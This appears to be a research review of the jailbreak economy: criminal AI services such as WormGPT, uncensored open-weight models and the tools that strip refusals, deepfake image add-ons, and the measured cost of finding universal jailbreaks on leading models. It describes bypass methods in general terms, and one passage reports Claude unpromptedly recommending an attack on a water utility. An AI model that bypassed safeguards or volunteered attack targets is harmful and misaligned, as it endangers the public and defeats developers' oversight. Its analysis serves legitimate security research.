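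A prompt that has been on a public website for weeks therefore probably fails against the best-guarded models on subjects their classifiers cover, such as biological weapons. This is an inference from how the defences work, and repeating the 2023 test on current models would give better evidence. The universal jailbreaks that AISI has found in recent models don't contradict it, because they came from expert testers looking for new weaknesses. Shared tips evidently still worked in late 2025 where the rules are harder to enforce automatically. For example, an image tool has to allow pictures of people in swimwear, and it can't easily determine whether the woman in a photograph has agreed to be shown that way.

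Automated discovery of jailbreaks could make these communities less important. In September 2026, a guest on the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* explained how researchers train AI attackers through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. He also described jailbreaks that worked on small open-weight models and then transferred directly to leading systems. Earlier jailbreaks also transferred, and the best of the ChatGPT prompts from 2023 succeeded more than 90% of the time on four other companies' models. But when an attacker practises privately on an open-weight model, the developer of the target model sees nothing until the jailbreak is ready. An attacker with a system like this could replace a blocked jailbreak without waiting for someone on Discord to improve it, and wouldn't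 need to post the new one anywhere.

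## Who sells jailbroken and unrestricted AI services, and do they work?

Jailbreaks on public forums are free, but users have to find them, test them and replace them when developers block them. Since 2023, sellers on underground forums have offered to do this work for a fee, a business often called jailbreak-as-a-service. Their customers get a chat window and a promise of no refusals. Other sellers trade in stolen or resold accounts on mainstream AI services.

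### The first systematic study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. The team at Indiana University collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. They sorted the listings with GPT-4, checked the results by hand, and found only 25 that offered an AI service for crime. These advertised 14 services from 11 sellers, one of whom had posted 11 of the listings. Most sellers had opened their accounts after February 2023 and used them mainly to promote these products.

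The study's total of 212 includes 198 public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. Lin and colleagues searched for chatbots that advertised harmful uses and kept those that gave at least one usable answer in three tries at a request for malicious code, a phishing email or a scam website. On FlowGPT, these projects averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. Even in 2023, most of the supply was on open websites, and these projects probably reached far more people than the paid services did.

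The paid services cost between $5 and $199, usually as a monthly subscription. Lin and colleagues compare this with $399 for a conventional computer worm on the same forums, which makes the AI services look cheaper than they were. The worm was finished malware, whereas subscribers could only use the AI service to try to write some. A $199 monthly subscription also cost more in total than the worm by the third month.

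Lin and colleagues could trace the income of one service, WormGPT, because they found its Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses. Between July 20 and September 12, 2023, those addresses received 84 payments totaling $28,325. That is good money for a small seller, but it came from at most 84 customers, and fewer if any paid more than once. The income also doesn't show that the product worked. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

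The researchers paid for two more services and received nothing. Another seller grew suspicious when they asked how well the product performed, and refused to sell. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, seven by paying and two as free samples. About three in ten of their payments bought nothing.

### What the customers got

Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of the nine services. They read the code where they had it, watched the network traffic, and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written an answer. Six of the seven ran on OpenAI models and one on an altered version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Three of the six used older models that would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. Of the 198 public projects, 174 used GPT-3.5, also an OpenAI model. One paid service's jailbreak resembled a prompt posted on a public website.

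To test quality, the researchers sent each service 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, three times each. The table covers the seven services whose model they identified.

| Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Malicious code that compiled | Phishing emails that were readable and passed a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| $90 a month | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 5% | 0% |
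| $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 67% | 25% |
| $150 | Older OpenAI model | 52% | 67% |
| $10 | Older OpenAI model | 57% | 27% |
| $0.78 for 50 messages | Older OpenAI model | 65% | 13% |
| $10 for 100 messages | Altered Llama 2 | 21% | 13% |

Price did not indicate quality. Lin and colleagues list the $120 service as running on a censored model, so its customers were apparently paying for ordinary GPT-3.5 with its refusals still in place.

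In a harder test, the researchers asked for programs that would exploit two documented flaws in a particular piece of software. The services wrote 50 programs, of which 22 compiled but none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. The services did somewhat better at generic attacks. When the researchers added programs written for a third flaw, seven of 39 succeeded against a training system deliberately filled with weaknesses.

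The services' phishing emails were also mediocre. In a survey, 83 people recognised 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The survey didn't show sender addresses, which would have exposed many of the emails in real life, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than either percentage alone.

These results date from the GPT-3.5 era. A service that passes its customers' requests to a 2026 model should produce much better code and emails, as long as its jailbreak works.

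By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two had lost their websites. But 24 of the original 25 advertisements were still up, so counting advertisements would overstate how many services still worked.

### The market since then

In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho write that by the end of 2025 new brands were appearing less often and the market had settled around a handful of lasting sellers. They found no seller that had trained its own model. Most were still reselling jailbroken commercial models, which makes sense because training a competitive model is so expensive. One service charged $300 a month for what it described as an uncensored model running on its own computers, but Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that it was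 passing requests to a mainstream provider and disguising where they went.

WormGPT closed in August 2023, but unrelated sellers still use the name. The security company Rapid7 reports in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) that their products share no code with the original and are often just interfaces to commercial or open-weight models. Rapid7 puts entry prices at a few dozen dollars and the most elaborate systems at thousands, but warns that prices change quickly. It finds that criminals mostly use AI for routine work, such as writing and translating messages to victims, debugging code, forging documents and sorting through stolen data.

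Interest in jailbreaks seems to have grown. Group-IB, also a security company, counted 251 requests for jailbreaks or listings offering them by the end of the third quarter of 2025, almost twice its total for 2024. The total is still small for a market that supposedly serves criminals around the world, and some of the growth could come from watching more forums.

All three companies sell security products, which gives them a reason to make the threat sound large. Trend Micro's report says the barrier to entry "has collapsed", but it also finds that the services work much as they did before. Academic studies of the forums are better evidence, and they describe a weaker market.

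*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examined 163 threads from 21 forums, from January to July 2025. Flare, a threat-intelligence company that employs one of the researchers, supplied the threads, including some from invitation-only forums that academics can rarely read. Forum members mentioned 27 AI products for criminals, only six of them more than twice. They dismissed several as scams or as mainstream chatbots with a jailbreak and a new name. ChatGPT came up in 32 threads, compared with 13 for WormGPT.

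Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) conducted the largest forum study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts. They found that talk of purpose-built criminal models had declined since early 2024 and forum members had largely turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. This fits with Group-IB's count. Demand for jailbreaks may have grown while interest in the branded products fell.

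### Stolen and resold accounts

Some customers don't need a jailbreak and just want to use a mainstream model cheaply or without giving their name. In June 2025, a seller on one of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Other forum members shared ways to claim free subscriptions with false identities.

A resold account helps a buyer get around safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is, because a ban falls on somebody else's account and the buyer can get another. The model can still refuse requests. Rapid7 points out that stolen access keys, the codes that let a program use a model, can also give access to more capable business versions at the victim's expense. Stolen company accounts may also contain source code, contracts and customer data, so the thief can profit from them without using the model.

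Hughes and colleagues confirm that accounts are traded briskly on the forums. They also found that scams offering access to Anthropic's Claude without ever providing it increased markedly in the first half of 2026. This suggests growing demand, since such scams only work if people want real access. Microsoft has taken legal action against resellers of stolen AI access, which a provider can do even when nobody has broken its model's safeguards.

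### Why there is so much fraud

Buyers of criminal services, like buyers of prompts, struggle to judge what they are paying for, and they can't complain to a payment company or a court. Suppose a working service is worth $100 a month to a buyer (an invented figure). If three in ten sellers deliver nothing, as in Lin and colleagues' purchases, the buyer should pay no more than $70. If half of the services that do arrive are useless, the limit drops to $35.

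An honest seller who spends $50 a month on each customer can't stay in business if buyers pay less than that, but a fraudster with no costs can. As honest sellers leave, buyers are more likely to be cheated, so they offer even less. The economist George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, with used cars as his example.

Sellers try to stop the spiral with screenshots, free samples and customer reviews. Some buyers insist on escrow, where a third party holds the money until the product arrives. These measures protect buyers better from sellers who deliver nothing than from sellers who deliver a poor product. As with ordinary prompts, the seller picks the samples, and a trial may end before a developer's next update breaks the jailbreak. Asking detailed questions is risky, as Lin and colleagues discovered, because it makes a buyer look like a researcher or a police officer.

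Buyers also have to trust the seller with their secrets. In the threads Dupont and colleagues studied, experienced forum members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic monitored their conversations and cooperated with the police. But they also worried that a criminal service might be a police trap, or that its owner would keep a copy of whatever they stole. One warned that the maker of an automated calling tool could directly collect the passwords that customers tricked victims into giving up.

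A service that relies on a commercial model can lose its accounts, its jailbreak or the model itself, which makes a quick fraud more tempting to the seller than a lasting business. Ciancaglini and Sancho see the same weakness in malicious software that requests new code from a commercial model as it runs, including two examples that Google reported in November 2025. A provider that finds the access key inside such a program can revoke the key and cut off every copy that uses it. Sellers can avoid this dependence by using an open-weight model, but they then have to pay for the computers and usually end up with a weaker product.

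Developers have also made jailbreaks stop working sooner. Hughes and colleagues report that after late 2024, forum members complained that methods were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. This makes a seller who keeps finding new ones more valuable, but it also raises that seller's costs.

Convenience may explain why the remaining customers pay for these services when so many jailbreaks circulate for free. Lin and colleagues found that free public jailbreaks could produce content very similar to that of the paid services. The paid services are probably useful to novices because someone else has chosen a model, set it up and provided a simple chat window. In 2025, one forum member offered $120 an hour for help with finding and installing unrestricted models. Researchers haven't measured how much customers value this convenience.

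### Do the services make crime easier for beginners?

Many security companies believe these services work. Rapid7 argues that cheap services let inexperienced people produce phishing messages, scam scripts and malicious code at scale. Hughes and colleagues are far more sceptical, and their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic".

The study used 97,895 threads related to AI that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them in detail. The threads about criminal AI services were full of requests for free access and speculation about the future. People posted excited accounts of getting a chatbot to discuss illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. But the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used the services to learn or to build working tools. People who appeared to be the developers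 of one well-known service admitted that customers could do just as well with ChatGPT and a familiar jailbreak.

One reason is that underground forums already offer beginners ready-made scripts, website templates and attack tools, many of them free. A person who can download a working program gains little from a chatbot that might write a faulty one. The capability gain may therefore be small even if the elicitation gap is large. Newcomers also value the company of other hackers, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

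Programming with AI also takes some skill. Forum members repeatedly explained that a user has to know what to ask for and how to recognise a mistake. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary tasks that no model would refuse.

Fraudsters seem to talk about AI even less than hackers do. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine communities on the dark-web forum Dread, with about 373,000 posts and comments up to January 2026. Only 0.30% contained any of the study's AI terms. The names of criminal models such as WormGPT appeared 109 times. One hacking community produced 62% of the posts and comments about AI, while the communities for exploiting banks and laundering money produced only eight of them in total.

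Sundriyal and colleagues nevertheless describe AI as spreading rapidly, because mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. Both descriptions are accurate, but the growth started from almost nothing. A count of mentions also misses anyone who uses AI without talking about it, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot polish an email and has little reason to mention it.

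The main weakness of all the forum studies is that successful criminals may keep quiet, and the most capable groups may not use these forums at all. Hughes and colleagues reply that when a method works, people on the forums normally start selling tools, guides and support for it, and the researchers found no such trade around AI for hacking. Dupont and colleagues provide some independent support, as they also found plenty of doubt about AI on the invitation-only forums they studied. They judged that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025.

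Models have become much more capable since then, so Hughes and colleagues looked again at threads up to July 10, 2026. They found that many forum members had started using Claude for programming from January, just as legitimate programmers had. Agent skills were also in heavy demand. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and people who finished a project often found that they couldn't make money from it. The second sample was much smaller, with 575 threads for close reading.

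Individual attacks give more support to the idea that cybercrime now requires less skill. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and continued. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that discovered the attack, said that somebody with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. An analyst at another company noted that the AI might have invented the Bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the data had not been encrypted in a recoverable way. A victim who paid might therefore not have recovered the data, and the attacker might not have received the money.

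According to *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), by the security company ThreatDown, an attacker with no background in industrial control systems targeted a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in early 2026. The attacker was using Claude to survey possible targets. Claude found the utility's control system without being specifically asked to, recognised its importance and recommended an attack, which failed. Claude's help was a real gain for the attacker, who might not have known what the system was. But Claude is a mainstream model, so the case does little to support the claims of people who sell models made for crime.

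The evidence for the services themselves is strongest where customers can judge the result at a glance. Hughes and colleagues found a seller in 2023 who made fake nude images of women for $1 each, and describe such services as apparently popular. The buyer needed no technical skill and could see immediately whether the picture was convincing. Scam text is similarly easy to judge, at least when the fraudster reads the victim's language. Forum members also described using cloned voices and AI-written messages in romance scams, though many said they still had to do much of the work themselves and that few people made a steady income.

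The view that the services are mostly hype is better supported for hacking, at least until mid-2026. A customer who can't tell why a program has failed gets little from a model that merely agrees to write it. An agent that tests and repairs its own code could change this, because the customer would no longer have to work out what went wrong. Hughes and colleagues looked for sellers of AI systems that could run a criminal business from end to end, and found none on the forums they studied.

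## How do models with their safety training removed reach users?

Someone who wants a model that rarely refuses can download one for free from a public repository instead of paying a criminal for it. These repositories hold thousands of uncensored models, many of which run on a home computer. Their publishers are mostly individuals and small teams working in the open.

The most detailed description of this trade is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026). 10a Labs is an AI security company, so its figures are weaker evidence than academic work. Two academic studies from 2025 cover much of the same material and provide a check.

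### From one altered model to many copies

10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and GitHub for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. On Hugging Face, it searched for keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese and checked everything published by 15 known producers, which gave 17,727 candidates. It then used GPT-5 to remove the 30% that were irrelevant and classify the other 12,360. These were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 combinations of an uncensored model with another model, and 178 harmful training datasets.

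No human checked a sample of these decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The search also left out private repositories and Chinese hosting sites. 10a Labs counted repositories, so the same model can appear several times.

A compressed copy of a model stores each parameter less precisely. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters from 16 gigabytes to 4, which an ordinary laptop can handle, though the answers may get slightly worse. Compression barely affects how often a model refuses, so someone compressing a model whose refusals have already been removed doesn't need to know how to remove them.

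The originals averaged about 2.4 copies each, but the spread was very uneven. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies by other accounts, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two.

At least 1,055 accounts have published an original, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated. Over a thousand accounts have done it, but three made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. One of the other two says it belongs to the same team as the largest, so the 52% comes from two groups.

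Only 24% of producers also make copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. They have little need to, since a redistributor can copy any public model. The largest redistributor also accepts requests from users, so its choice of models partly reflects demand.

### From copies to applications

A model on its own is a very large file, and most people want a chat window to use it through. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Users can also reach uncensored models through the messaging app Telegram, which 110 of the applications mention. They can message a model there like any other contact, without installing anything.

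10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The last part of this definition is broad and could include a lot of adult fiction. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. 10a Labs classed the other 75% of applications as ambiguous and had no category for harmless ones.

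*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter count and found a much lower share. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and found 14 (6%) that served malicious purposes, all for sexual role-play or stories. Some of the difference may reflect real change since mid-2025, but the counts' different definitions probably explain more of it. Most of the applications seem to have few users. The 1,643 that 10a Labs found had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

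Businesses use the same supply chain. One company that sells access to AI models paid the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to make one for its service. Other accounts then produced 73 copies of that model. On GitHub, 77 projects use the model or the company's paid interface, and at least one is a clone of WormGPT.

### What drives the growth?

10a Labs argues that an automated tool released in late 2025 greatly increased the supply of uncensored models, but that the number of applications grew because models had become easier to install.

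Before the tool, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its inner workings. Now it can take only a few minutes, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026). Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

The timing fits the first claim well. The tool was used to make none of the originals from October 2025 but 132 of those from November, or 55.5% of the month's total. People made the other 106 or so in other ways. That is close to the old average, so the tool's output seems to have added to the usual supply. In early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held for the whole period, people were making about 183 a month with the tool and 155 without it, and the tool would account directly for roughly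 three-quarters of the increase.

The rest could come from new base models or growing interest. It could also come from the tool, because producers often don't state which method they used. 10a Labs could count only models that were still online, so its count understates the early months, but deletions could hardly explain such a sudden jump in November.

The tool also seems to have brought in new people. The number of accounts that had ever published an original rose from about 640 to 1,055, and the number of new producers per month rose from about 29 to about 92. Just under half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

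Danger doesn't increase in proportion to the number of originals, because a fifth uncensored version of the same model gives users little they didn't already have. One account used the tool on 72 families of base model in 79 days.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the tool existed, so the tool can't have started it. 10a Labs attributes the growth to a popular free program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this program, while those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The program offers the model family used by 30% of the applications by default.

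This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. The timing rules out one cause but doesn't establish another. AI coding assistants also improved a lot in 2025, which made any small application quicker to write. 10a Labs didn't count applications built on ordinary open-weight models over the same months. If those grew just as fast, the growth would have little to do with uncensored models in particular. The 10a Labs data also end too early to show whether the surge in new models led to more applications later in 2026.

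### Why the counts differ

In the other academic study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 there, even though they stopped collecting data two months earlier.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection ended | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| What counted | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | Models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards | Models that someone had altered to stop refusals, with copies, combinations and datasets |
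| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Share that were compressed copies | 75% | 47.5% | 66% |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Sokhansanj searched for words associated with uncensored models. Lin and colleagues started with about 1,200 known examples and traced family relationships between models, so a model derived from an uncensored one, or trained on a harmful dataset, was likely to count as uncensored. This method can find uncensored models that aren't labeled as such.

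The study also includes ordinary models. Its most downloaded model, with about 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose one that the French company Mistral released without refusal training, so there was none to remove. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of the study's downloads, and most of them are also general-purpose. The download figures are therefore weak evidence of demand for deliberately altered models.

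Compressed copies inflate all three totals. Without them, Lin and colleagues' count falls to about 2,950 models and 10a Labs' to about 4,000. That difference is fairly modest, given that the studies ended eight months apart and the new tool came out in between.

The download counts Sokhansanj collected are a better guide to demand. They total 43 million across the roughly 90% of repositories in his study that had download figures, only slightly more than the 38 million for a single popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Downloads still don't show how many people use the models, because one person may download the same model many times.

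### Do the models comply, and do criminals use them?

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1%, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.) Model size made no clear difference. Lin and colleagues got a similar result with different requests: 84 uncensored models answered 69% of them, and 22 ordinary models answered 23%.

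So a model sold or shared as uncensored may still refuse a fair number of requests. Sokhansanj also counted partial compliance, and his requests ranged from making drugs to writing a poem in praise of Tibetan independence. He measured whether a model answered, and an answer can be wrong or useless. Many of these models are also small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits home computers but makes them far smaller than the leading models.

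There is some evidence of criminal use, but it is limited. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Of these, 20 advertised services. In the other 12, experienced members recommended models or explained how to build a free substitute for products like WormGPT. Sellers of such products can lose many customers to one good guide.

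The researchers also identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of them, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 a month or more. Reporters had found prompts about child sexual abuse on it.

The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. WYSU mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research a bombing. The claim may be a boast. Nobody can count such cases, because the models run offline and their developers never see the conversations.

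### Image models made to order

Demand is much easier to see for image models. Users of Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, post public requests for models and offer rewards. Most requests are for a small add-on file that lets an existing model draw a particular person, character or style. These files usually add an ability as well as getting around limits. Like uncensored language models, they run on the user's own computer, where no filter checks the pictures.

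*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for an add-on and 30% for finished images. Nearly half involved adult content, and by September 2024 more than half of each week's requests did.

The average reward was $5 to $6, in a virtual currency that users buy with real money. Requesters paid a total of about $27,300, although some also made private payments that the researchers couldn't see. WormGPT took in slightly more than that in eight weeks. Some of WormGPT's buyers got nothing, but 84% of the requests ended with an award. Requesters are better protected because they see the entries before choosing a winner.

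The requests included 323 for deepfakes (realistic images of identifiable people), and 289 of these targeted women. Most targets were public figures, but when the feature launched, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a private person with no significant online presence.

Paid requests are a very small part of this trade. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Even if all 323 requests had produced a model, they would account for less than 1% of the total. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) used a different method and counted 33,804 models of identifiable people, about 15% of its sample.

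Money doesn't seem to have motivated most of the makers. Tips for all the celebrity models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one model, while a small group shared many, including one account that uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled about 15,000 popular models by hand. They found 2,083 that depicted real people, and 96% of these depicted women. Makers often hinted at sexual use without stating it, probably because Civitai banned sexual images of real people on its pages. The researchers generated no images themselves, so they inferred the models' purpose from names, tags and descriptions.

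A better base model can set off a rush of new add-ons. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. As with the applications, the timing suggests a link, but other things may have changed that month.

### What happens when a site removes a model

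Rules have little effect if nobody enforces them consistently. Civitai banned requests for content depicting real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. The site had also been placing a notice on these requests saying that only non-sexual images were allowed, but the notice was missing from 42% of the deepfake requests that involved adult content.

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* cites pressure from payment processors and new laws. The site deleted at least 50,000 models. It had announced the ban in advance, and users organised on Discord to save what they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Their names were so generic that a search for the person wouldn't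 find them, but users could look them up through a separate index.

The removal partly succeeded. About one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face, and people could no longer find them there by simply searching for a celebrity's name. Others may have reappeared on sites that nobody checked, and anyone who had already downloaded a model still had it. Advance notice gave the archivists time to work, so a sudden removal might have achieved more.

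Hugging Face also removes some material, and Lin and colleagues found that it acted mainly on users' complaints. Transformer checked on users it had identified in an earlier investigation and reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that most still seemed to have their accounts, though some or all of their content was gone. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating missing safeguards.

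Removing an original model does little once others have copied it. Suppose Hugging Face deleted half of all uncensored repositories at random. A model with no copies would have a 50% chance of surviving. A model with two copies would survive unless all three repositories were deleted, so its chance would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Copies on other sites would raise this further. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms, most of them Chinese.

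But if the same account made both copies, closing it removes both. This is why 10a Labs regards redistributors as the narrowest point in the supply chain. Closing three accounts would remove about half of the compressed copies, while closing the 22 most prolific producers would remove 31% of the originals and none of the copies.

How much this would affect users depends on which versions they download. Compressed models, the kind redistributors publish, probably receive well over 10% of downloads. Sokhansanj put their share at 10.1%, but he treated any repository without a clear label as uncompressed, and the largest redistributor in 10a Labs' study received 21.5% of all the downloads he tracked. The share may be higher still among application developers, many of whom get their models through a program whose downloads he didn't count.

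If a redistributor's account were closed, other people could also take over its work. Compression is largely automatic, and Hugging Face offers a free service for it. One account that used to supply many of the most popular compressed models had become less active by 2025, but the supply kept growing. Closing the big redistributors' accounts would probably cause a shortage, but it would be temporary unless the site also removed the original models and kept watching for replacements.

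One of the three largest redistributors, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of the models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many, or whether the site or the owner removed the account. Comparing downloads and new applications before and after the disappearance could show how much one large redistributor matters.

The developer of the automated tool told NPR that he is already working to keep it available if the large platforms start removing uncensored models. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that giving only the powerful access to unrestricted models would entrench their power.

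Developers could make their models harder to misuse before release. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising than refusal training, because altering the model then exposes less dangerous knowledge. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, still described safeguards for open-weight models as immature. These models were then less than a year behind the best closed ones.

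Stricter removal would also harm legitimate users. Security researchers use uncensored models to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Safety researchers need them to find out what a model can do once its refusals are gone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), for example, compared original and altered versions of Meta's Llama models. The altered versions had about as much knowledge of biology relevant to weapons as the originals, but they complied with up to 95% of dangerous requests, while most of the originals complied with fewer than 5%.

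Large laboratories can make their own altered models for such work. Independent researchers, novelists and people tired of needless refusals rely more on public copies. Closing a redistributor could also remove ordinary models it had compressed for people with cheap computers. One of the three largest redistributors has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs identified only 364 as uncensored. Removing only those 364 would avoid most of this loss, but the site would need a more reliable way to identify uncensored models than a single unchecked pass by a language model.

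## What does it cost to find a jailbreak, and who pays for one?

An uncensored model is free but usually weaker than the best closed models. Anyone who wants forbidden help from those stronger models needs a jailbreak, and somebody has to spend time or money finding it. What the finder spends, the bounty a developer pays and the price a criminal pays can differ widely, and the evidence is much better for some of these amounts than for others.

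### What a price can reveal about security

Measuring security in dollars comes from research on ordinary software. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed judging a product by its cost to break, defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already estimated what an attack would cost with the cheapest tools and the best known methods. By this reasoning, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, unless the thief can use the same attack ten or more times. A universal jailbreak can be reused like this, so even one that is expensive to find can be cheap per use.

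Nobody can directly observe the lowest cost of breaking a product, but Schechter explained how payments can set limits on it. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product, and somebody sells it one. A criminal could have bought the attack for the same amount, so breaking the rival's product costs at most $5,000. To find a lower limit for its own product, the company offers a reward for each distinct flaw and fixes every one reported until the reports stop. If a $20,000 reward then goes unclaimed, probably nobody can find another flaw for less. The encryption company RSA offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys, and the unclaimed rewards reassured its customers.

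The lower limit is reliable only if people who could find a flaw know about the reward, are allowed to compete for it and trust the company to pay. If only the first finder is paid, someone with a one-in-five chance of being first should value a $25,000 reward at $5,000. Buyers and sellers also need to agree on what counts as a working attack, and any price goes out of date when the product changes.

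Real markets rarely meet these conditions. In *Vulnerability markets*, a 2005 talk, Böhme called the trade in software flaws "neither structured nor liquid", meaning that it had no standard goods and no steady flow of sales. He later compared four types of market in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* and found notable differences, so a price from one type may not mean the same thing in another. Ozment analysed Schechter's scheme as an auction in 2004 and described its output as a relative measure of security. Such prices are better for ranking products than for establishing what an attacker would spend.

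A sale price also depends on how long the attack will keep working. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, written by someone who had tried to sell two software exploits, warns that an exploit is valuable only while few people know about it, so its price can drop from extremely high to almost nothing in an instant. A low price for a jailbreak could therefore mean that the model is easy to break, or that its developer fixes weaknesses so quickly that nobody will pay much for one.

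### The same attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of breaking four leading models. In July 2026, the researchers, mainly from the AI safeguard-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, tried the same 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Software assembled 1,000 of the candidates at random from 67 techniques, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

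Most of the techniques came from published research, public code and online communities that trade jailbreaks. The researchers adapted them instead of copying prompts word for word because they expected developers to have already blocked widely circulated prompts.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers first tested each candidate jailbreak on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). Stopping most of the failures early kept the test affordable.

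| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 designed by the expert | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,000 |

Expertise made a big difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random candidates were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random search, which suggests that skill helped exploit the same weaknesses more reliably and didn't uncover new ones.

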